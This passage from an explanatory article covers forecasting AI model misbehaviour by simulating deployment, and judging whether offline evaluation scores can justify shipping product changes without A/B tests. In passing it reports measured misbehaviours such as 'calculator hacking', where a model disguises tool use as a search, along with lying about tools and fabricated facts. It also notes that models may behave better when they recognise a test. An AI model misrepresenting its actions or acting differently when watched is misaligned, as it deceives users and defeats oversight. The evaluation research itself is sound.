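| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases. The largest error of the 20 was for calculator hacking, which means using a web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

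### Did the simulation beat simpler forecasts?

The team compared the simulation with two baselines. The first assumed that each behaviour would be as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The second used OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and converted the results into rates using past releases. This second baseline covered only the nine kinds of disallowed content for which such tests existed.

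Overall, the simulation did not predict behaviour better than the previous model's rates did (p = 0.66), although it was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours. The scoring rule gives common behaviours the most weight. The simulation was much more accurate on lying about tools, but a similar loss of accuracy on fabricated facts cancelled that gain. Its error on calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

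The simulation did better than the challenging-prompts baseline for six of the nine behaviours (p = 0.047). But the team had corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmation. The original pre-release forecasts didn't significantly beat either baseline.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. Some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates in their paper give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

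The simulation looks better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For eight of them, its forecast was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor for these behaviours, and nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

The fairest evidence for the simulation is probably how often it correctly predicted the direction of change, compared with challenging prompts. Over three releases, the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of them, and challenging prompts did so in seven. In three of their six misses, challenging prompts had produced no extremist content from either model, so they gave no prediction. Across all 27 cases, including small changes,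 the simulation was right in 20 and challenging prompts in 16.

Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests.

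Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the team also tried the method with WildChat. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent conversations. With WildChat, the method correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 64% of the time, which is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing between models.

Replay is also unsuitable for very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The study left out business customers, API users and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts may not hold for them.

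### Simulating tools

After the release, the team could check where the errors came from. They had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own recorded conversations and compared the rates with those in real use. Any difference beyond chance had to come from the simulation, since the model and the conversations were the same. They then compared these replies with those GPT-5.4 had written in GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolated the effect of changing the conversations.

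The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. Without the errors it introduced, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team thinks the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software used in the real product, which it has since fixed.

Tool use is harder to test. A coding model may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and the files and websites from the original conversation may have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would risk causing the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

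The team therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model was given a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. With these additions, the judge picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

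This shows that the simulated sessions look real to a judge based on GPT-5.4, the same model that generated the tool responses. A response can look real and still be wrong, for example if it reports that a faulty program passed its tests. OpenAI also reports that the rates of misbehaviour in simulated GPT-5.4 sessions were just about within the error bars of the real rates, which is more reassuring.

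The bank Nubank uses simulation to discard bad versions of its customer service agents before live tests with customers, not to forecast how often an agent will succeed. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the agents call simulated tools, which return made-up responses in the correct format. Running 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and Nubank has caught failed tool calls and a wrongly configured server this way.

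### How users react to the new model

Replay and OTROPE share another limit that better tools wouldn't remove. Users wrote all their messages to the old model, so neither method shows how they would have responded to the new one. Users may push back more often if the new model is vaguer, or give it longer or riskier tasks if it is more capable. As with compounding error in driving, a small difference in one reply can change the rest of the conversation.

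Suppose a new model normally misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 replies, but in 1 in 50 after a user complains. With the old model, 2% of messages are complaints, so replay would forecast 138 cases per 100,000 replies. If the new model annoys people and complaints rise to 10%, the actual rate will be 290 per 100,000, about twice the forecast, even though replay measured both error rates perfectly.

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. To check the source of their errors, they also replaced GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's own, which include users' reactions to that model. This changed the simulated rates by a factor of at most about 2.5, which gives a rough idea of how much those reactions mattered, though the factor also includes changes unrelated to the model, such as the time of year.

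This is encouraging for small updates, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products, and many of their rates of misbehaviour were close. The team warns that the method may not work as well after a sudden jump in what a model can do. Old conversations contain few requests for things the old model couldn't do, so a developer has to observe people using the new model to learn what they do with its new abilities.

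## Whether recorded scores are enough to approve a change

A company may change a chatbot's instructions, search tool or underlying model many times a month. The most reliable check is an A/B test, which gives the change to a random group of users and compares their outcomes with those of users who didn't get it. But an A/B test can take a week or more, and a company has enough traffic for only a limited number of them. Companies would therefore like to approve some changes from offline scores alone.

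### Same record, different decision

Recorded scores are enough to make a decision only if candidates with the same scores always require the same decision. Suppose the peptide laboratory wants to turn its peptides into drugs but has recorded only whether they dissolve. Two peptides that dissolve have the same record. If one of them is toxic, the laboratory should discard it and keep the other, but a better model of solubility won't help it choose between them.

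Mansouri and Arai (2026) show in *Deployment-complete benchmarking* that this holds for anything computed from the same record, including confidence estimates. The laboratory needs either a new measurement or an assumption that connects toxicity to solubility.

They simulated a case in which the decision depended on a property that the benchmark didn't measure. They built 95% intervals with conformal prediction, the method from the protein experiments, and calibrated them on the measured properties. The intervals contained the true value 94.98% of the time for measured properties but only 10.07% of the time for the unmeasured one. Widening the intervals to allow for the unmeasured part raised coverage to 94.91%. The researchers could do this because they had designed the simulation and knew how large that part could be.

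Even with perfect accuracy on the measured properties, the unmeasured property can differ from its forecast by up to R·g, where g is the size of the component that the measured properties don't determine, and R is how far candidates with the same record can differ along it. With no measurement error, the record was enough to make the decision for all candidates at g = 0, 69.9% of them at g = 0.5 and 45.4% at g = 1.

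Mansouri and Arai then used real data from Tox21, a collection of laboratory tests of chemical compounds. They treated seven tests as the benchmark and an eighth, for a type of cell stress, as the property that mattered. Among groups of compounds with identical results on the seven tests, 97.9% contained both outcomes on the eighth. A single exception is enough for a group to count, however, and predicting the majority outcome in each group was wrong for only 1.19% of compounds.

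In the second data set, JARVIS, the benchmark was a material's predicted formation energy, and the decision depended on its band gap, an electronic property. In both cases, the researchers compared the majority rule with a cautious one that decided only the clearest cases and bought the missing measurement for the rest:

| Data | Wrong decisions, majority rule | Decided without buying | Wrong decisions, cautious rule |
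|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21 | 1.19% | 0.66% | 0.027% |
| JARVIS | 20.3% | 2.46% | 0.128% |

The cautious rule made far fewer mistakes mainly because it obtained the missing measurement for nearly every candidate. In Tox21, its error rate on the few compounds it decided without that measurement was about 4% (0.027 out of 0.66), higher than the majority rule's overall rate. There is therefore good evidence that the measurement was useful, but only weak evidence that the rule could identify when to skip it.

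Whether measurements are worth making depends on their cost relative to that of a wrong decision. In JARVIS, measuring 97.5% of the materials avoids wrong decisions on 20.2% of all materials. This is worthwhile if one measurement costs less than about 21% (20.2/97.5) of what a wrong decision costs. In Tox21, the limit is only about 1.2%. A related measurement can sometimes settle most cases. In another JARVIS test, adding a band gap calculated by a different method settled 72% of cases, with wrong decisions on 0.54% of all cases.

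### Why agreement with people isn't enough

Product teams can usually tolerate some bad approvals if they know roughly how many to expect. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out what a team has to know to release a change without an A/B test.

Teams often validate an offline test by checking that its verdicts match those of human reviewers, but a test can pass this check and still show the same gain for two changes that have opposite effects in deployment. Suppose a bank's customer-support assistant is scored by an automated judge whose verdicts match the reviewers' on every reply. Two changes each raise the share of correct replies by two percentage points. The first corrects the advice about lost bank cards, so more customers solve their problem. The second makes replies correct by listing every exception to the policy, so customers give up reading and phone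 the bank.

The team needs to know whether gains in score have predicted gains in deployment performance across many comparable changes. In medicine, this kind of relationship is called trial-level surrogacy. A blood marker may be higher in patients who live longer, but a drug that raises the marker doesn't necessarily extend life. Researchers therefore compare each drug's effect on the marker with its effect on survival across many trials. Here, each change to the product corresponds to one trial.

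Schultzberg proves that a score can explain everything that happens to individual users yet be useless for approving changes. In his example, every change affects users only through the score, and raises it by 1 or 2. In half the changes, the higher score improves the outcome by a total of 1, and in the other half it worsens the outcome by 1. The size of the score gain is unrelated to whether the outcome improves, so a team that sees only the gain can do no better than chance at picking the good changes. He also constructs the reverse case, where a change's effect on the score always equals its effect on the outcome, although the score doesn't explain individual users' outcomes.

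### How noise hides a real relationship

A team can use its log of past A/B tests to estimate how a change's effect on the offline score relates to its effect on the outcome in deployment. The log records both effects for each change, but they are estimates because the offline test has a limited number of questions and the A/B test has a limited number of users.

Let S be a change's true effect on the score and Y its true effect in use. The strength of the relationship is the squared correlation,

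R² = Cov(S, Y)² / (Var(S) · Var(Y)).

Independent measurement errors leave the covariance alone but add to both variances. If the error variances are V_S and V_Y, the team will instead find

observed R² = [Var(S) / (Var(S) + V_S)] · [Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + V_Y)] · R².

In Schultzberg's main example, the outcome is the share of customers whose problem the assistant solves. True effects on the score have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so true effects account for 4/5 = 0.8 of the measured variance. True effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and measurement error adds another 0.09, so the fraction is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the team will measure an R² of about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 and may wrongly give up on a fairly good offline test.

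Subtracting the error variances before calculating R² corrects for noise, and A/B test results already include these variances. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average and the corrected one too high by 0.03. A single corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17.

The correction assumes the two errors are uncorrelated. They will be correlated if the team scores the same conversations it uses to measure the outcome, because an unusually good batch of customers raises both the score and the measured outcome. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, the corrected estimate averaged 0.86 when the true value was 0.6.

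### Ship, test or reject

Suppose the average change in the log raises the score by 0.5 points and the share of solved problems by 0.05 points. A new change has a measured score gain of x, with a standard error of 1 point. Measured gains have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, and their covariance with the true effect in use is 0.465. If effects follow a normal distribution, the forecast effect in use is

0.05 + (0.465/5) · (x − 0.5) = 0.05 + 0.093 · (x − 0.5),

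and the true effect varies around this forecast with a standard deviation of 0.216.

For a score gain of 2 points, the forecast is 0.19, and the chance that the change does no good or does harm is about 19%. Without the score it would be 43%. If the team will accept a 10% chance, the forecast has to be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277. Solving for x gives the upper threshold, and the same calculation for rejecting a change that would have helped gives the lower one:

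| Measured score gain | Decision | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| +2.94 points or more | Ship | 14% |
| Between −3.02 and +2.94 | Run an A/B test | 80% |
| −3.02 points or less | Reject | 6% |

Even with a fairly strong relationship, four out of five changes need an A/B test. The 10% limit applies to a change exactly at the threshold, but across all the changes the team ships, about 5% fail to help.

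A more precise offline test lowers the upper threshold. The threshold is 2.36 with a standard error of 0.5 points and 5.18 with a standard error of 2 points. If R² were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the threshold would be 1.85. As R² approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit and the team tests every change, as it should when the offline score has no predictive value.

These figures assume that the team knows the relationship exactly. Schultzberg also simulated teams that estimated it from their logs and set a 5% limit on the rate of bad approvals. With 100 past changes in the logs, the actual rate exceeded the limit for 20% of teams and was nearly 17% for one. With 400 past changes, it exceeded the limit for 6% of teams.

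The team also has to assume that the next change resembles the earlier ones. Suppose edits to the instructions change both the score and the outcome by −3 on average, and new models change both by +3. Within each group, the two effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Pooling equal numbers of edits and new models gives each effect a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 and the two effects a covariance of 9, so R² is 81/100 = 0.81. That R² comes entirely from the difference between edits and new models, which the team can already tell apart, so the score can't help it choose between two edits.

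A similar problem arises if the team tries twenty versions of a change and submits only the highest-scoring one. That version's measured gain is partly luck, like the value predicted for the laboratory's winning molecule, so the log of ordinary changes no longer applies to it.

### When the judge treats new outputs differently

Many offline tests use a language model as the judge, and even rare mistakes by the judge can matter. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good replies and fails 95% of bad ones, and a change raises the true share of good replies from 63% to 65%.

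The judge passes 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55% of the old replies. If it is equally accurate on the new ones, it passes 0.90 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 60.25% of them. The measured gain is 1.7 points instead of 2.0, and every other change shrinks by the same factor of 0.85. This is harmless because the team can divide by 0.85 to recover the actual change, and R² stays the same.

If the style of the new replies makes the judge slightly less likely to pass good ones, so that it passes only 87% of them, it passes 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30% of the new replies overall. A real gain of 2.0 points is then measured as a loss of 0.25 points, and adding test questions would only make the team more confident in that wrong result.

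A change can also raise the score without improving the replies if the judge model scores the new style higher. Schultzberg notes that researchers have found language models rate their own text higher, so switching the product to the same model as the judge could have this effect.

Human reviewers can detect this bias by labelling replies from both versions, but measuring a three-point difference with a standard error of one point would require about 2,000 good replies from each version. With fewer labels, the team can only bound the error. If the judge's accuracy on the two versions might differ by up to three points in either direction, a measured loss of 0.25 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2.

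### What companies have found

Production studies have mostly found that offline scores can identify large improvements, but there is much less evidence that they can distinguish between small ones.

The clearest failure comes from the news site Upworthy, which ran thousands of A/B tests of alternative headlines and later released the results. For 183 of these headline changes, Schultzberg had a language model rate how clearly each headline described its article. The ratings and the test results were both fairly precise, so noise would have lowered the R² between them by only about a third. Even after correcting for noise, R² was 0.023. To ship without an A/B test, a change would have had to raise the rating by 134 points. The largest possible gain is 100, so every change would still need a test.

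Schultzberg deliberately chose clarity as a mismatched predictor of clicks, since a headline can attract clicks by holding something back. The result shows that a precise score can be almost useless for a particular decision, and that his rule handles such cases sensibly. It doesn't show that offline tests are poor in general.

Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, had far more success with a conversational assistant at Meta. They trained a classifier to predict from a conversation whether the user would return within six hours, then used it to score each version's replies to a fixed set of 4,832 prompts. Using past A/B tests, they fitted a formula that combined this score with three other facts known before the test, including whether the new model belonged to a higher or lower capability tier than the old one.

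They then froze the formula and applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. It made 75 confident forecasts, of which 58 matched a statistically significant result in use, and none had the wrong direction. The classifier score alone made 72, of which 24 were right and 31 pointed the wrong way. The researchers combine the share of forecasts that were right with the share of significant results that were forecast into a measure called F1:

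| Comparisons | Number | F1, classifier score alone | F1, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| Models from different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| Models from the same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% |

Nearly all the improvement came from comparisons between tiers, where the classifier had the direction backwards and the tier corrected it, an example of the pooling problem in real data. For models in the same tier, which are harder to choose between, 17 of the 42 confident forecasts had no significant result to confirm them, and the formula's advantage over the classifier could be zero. Li and colleagues recommend using the formula to decide which versions to test first, not to skip the test. On another set of 157 comparisons, the formula had an F1 of 72.4%, compared with 46.7% for the best of five other offline evaluators the company used.

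Replayed conversations are limited because users wrote their messages to the old model. Letting a simulated user continue for three turns raised F1 from 68% to 82% in one set of experiments. In a larger set, the gain was only 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7.

The bank Nubank reports a strong correlation between offline scores and customer satisfaction. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, compared eleven versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Customers were more satisfied with versions that had fewer failures according to automated judges. The two best versions cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by about 37, while a version that barely changed the failure rate had little effect on satisfaction.

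But the eleven changes weren't independent. The first version could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person, and later versions added tools and instructions, so almost any sensible measure would have improved along with satisfaction. Nubank had also used the scores to drop weak versions before the A/B tests. Such screening usually weakens a correlation by narrowing the range of scores, but it can also lead to an overestimate. In one of Schultzberg's examples, applying the noise correction to a screened log gives an R² of 1 when the true value is 0.6.

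Nubank's other agents suggest that a relationship learned on one product may not carry over to the next:

| Agent | Fall in judged failures | Gain in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | 20 to 25 points | 37 points |
| Debt management | 3.5 points | 40 points |
| Credit limits | 15 and 11 points on two measures | 4.5 points |

Each agent had its own judges, so a point of failure doesn't mean the same thing in each row, and a team couldn't use the first row to set a threshold for the other two agents.

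GitHub Copilot, which suggests edits while programmers type, is a harder case because many of the versions tested were closely related. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline scores with user behaviour across 20 A/B tests in two phases of development. None of the correlations it highlights was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and some changed sign between the phases.

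Models that scored higher on one benchmark of common editing situations tended to have more suggestions dismissed (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.60 in the two phases). Microsoft's explanation is that the score partly reflects how often a model makes suggestions at all. Another benchmark estimated how many suggestions users would accept for each one they rejected. Models with higher ratios tended to have fewer suggestions dismissed in both phases (−0.71 and −0.45), which is promising.

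The lack of significance is weak evidence against the benchmarks. Most of the correlations used only eight to ten A/B tests, and with ten tests a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, even without correction. Noise in the tests would also have pulled the correlations towards zero.

In another Copilot experiment, Microsoft kept the model the same and changed only the editor, so that a suggestion the user had ignored would no longer reappear in another form. Users dismissed 22% fewer suggestions. Both versions must get the same score on a benchmark that tests only the model, so that score can't be used to choose which one to release.

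Comparing different products can also give a different answer from comparing versions of one product. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) scored AI code review tools in two ways. Offline, it counted how many issues on an expert list each tool found in 50 sets of code changes. Online, it measured how often developers acted on each tool's comments in hundreds of thousands of public code changes.

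Across 11 tools, the rank correlation between offline and online scores was 0.69 for precision, the share of a tool's comments that were useful, but −0.05 for F1, which also counts missed issues. Experts list every issue they can find, while developers fix only those they care about, so the two methods count misses differently. But when the researchers ran offline tests before and after five clear shifts in a tool's online F1, the offline F1 moved in the same direction every time.

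If the directions were unrelated, all five would match one time in 32. The match is limited but useful evidence that a score can track changes within a product even when it ranks products badly. But all five shifts were large enough to be noticeable online, so the result doesn't extend to small updates.

Simulated users are another possible substitute for an A/B test. *UserArena* (2026) compared several simulators with a real test of one change to a shop's product ranking. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the real effect on clicks. The others in the main comparison reproduced between 0.4% and 30%, while two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, overestimated the effect. Because the comparison covered only one change, it doesn't show whether the best simulator would rank several changes correctly.

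Studies of this kind need a sensible baseline. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports an informative correlation of 0.67 between a language model's ratings of recommendation strategies and their results in A/B tests. Accuracy at picking winners is easier to misread, because public collections of A/B tests contain mostly successful changes. A judge that always prefers the new page would be no help in deciding what to release, but it would be right about 75 to 85% of the time on these collections, according to *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026).

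### Drift after the tests stop

Once a team starts shipping changes based on their scores alone, it stops collecting the evidence that justified relying on the scores. In the support example, only changes with score gains between −3.02 and +2.94 points get an A/B test. The team never learns what effect the changes above +2.94 had, so it is in the same position as the hospital that treated everyone above a threshold.

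The relationship between score gains and benefit to users can change, and it is most likely to stop holding when gains are large. Developers who work towards a score for long enough will find ways to raise it that don't help users. Schultzberg simulated this by letting the benefit in use rise with the true score gain up to 2 points and fall slowly beyond that. The simulated team still shipped about 19 of every 150 proposed changes, but the share of shipped changes that didn't help rose from under 6% to 31%, or roughly six in each period.

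The remaining A/B tests hardly reveal the problem, because few of the changes they cover have large true gains. A monitor using only those tests raised an alarm in 1.7% of simulated runs. Monitoring the scores wouldn't help either, because their distribution hadn't changed.

The solution is to test a random sample of the changes that the team would otherwise have shipped. The sample has to be random because, if the team tested only the changes it had doubts about, the results wouldn't represent the rest. Testing needn't delay the release, since most users get the change at once while a small random group keeps the old version for comparison.

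In the example, shipped changes should raise the share of solved problems by 0.38 points on average, so the team can compare the audit results with that figure. When the team audited 40% of shipped changes, a monitor detected the drift in 96% of runs, typically after three and a half periods, or about 27 audits. The number of bad changes shipped after the drift began fell from 59 to 23 per run.

An audit rate of 40% is high, and a team that ships only a few changes a month would need a long time to collect 27 audits even if it audited every one. Schultzberg leaves open which rate is best. The simulated drift was also sudden and severe, and a slow drift would take more audits to notice. In the studies described here, no company has yet reported running audits like these on changes it shipped based on scores.

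Routine monitoring can't replace audits. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of California, where self-driving car companies had to report how often a test car's automated system disengaged. That number depends on where and how much a company drives as well as on how good its system is, so a lower number doesn't show that a car is safer. Similarly, complaints about a chatbot may fall after a change because the chatbot is better or because fewer people are using it. Comparing the results with those of a randomly chosen group of users who don't get the change separates these two explanations.

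### When the law requires a new assessment

Regulators have to decide which changes a company may make without asking again. The EU AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

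The requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy, so a provider has to judge whether an update has affected accuracy in use. A recorded score is an obvious check, but an unchanged score doesn't prove that accuracy in use is unchanged. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act makes an exception for changes that the provider set out in advance and documented in the first assessment.

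These duties don't apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in July 2026, an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

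Such a plan resembles Schultzberg's rule because the manufacturer has to fix the test and the passing mark before it sees the result. How much protection this gives depends on the test. Suppose a plan let a company update its heart attack model whenever the new version was better calibrated on recent hospital records. The retrained model that led doctors to stop prescribing the drug would pass. The plan would have to require a test that compares patients' outcomes under the old and new versions to catch this before the update reached every hospital.
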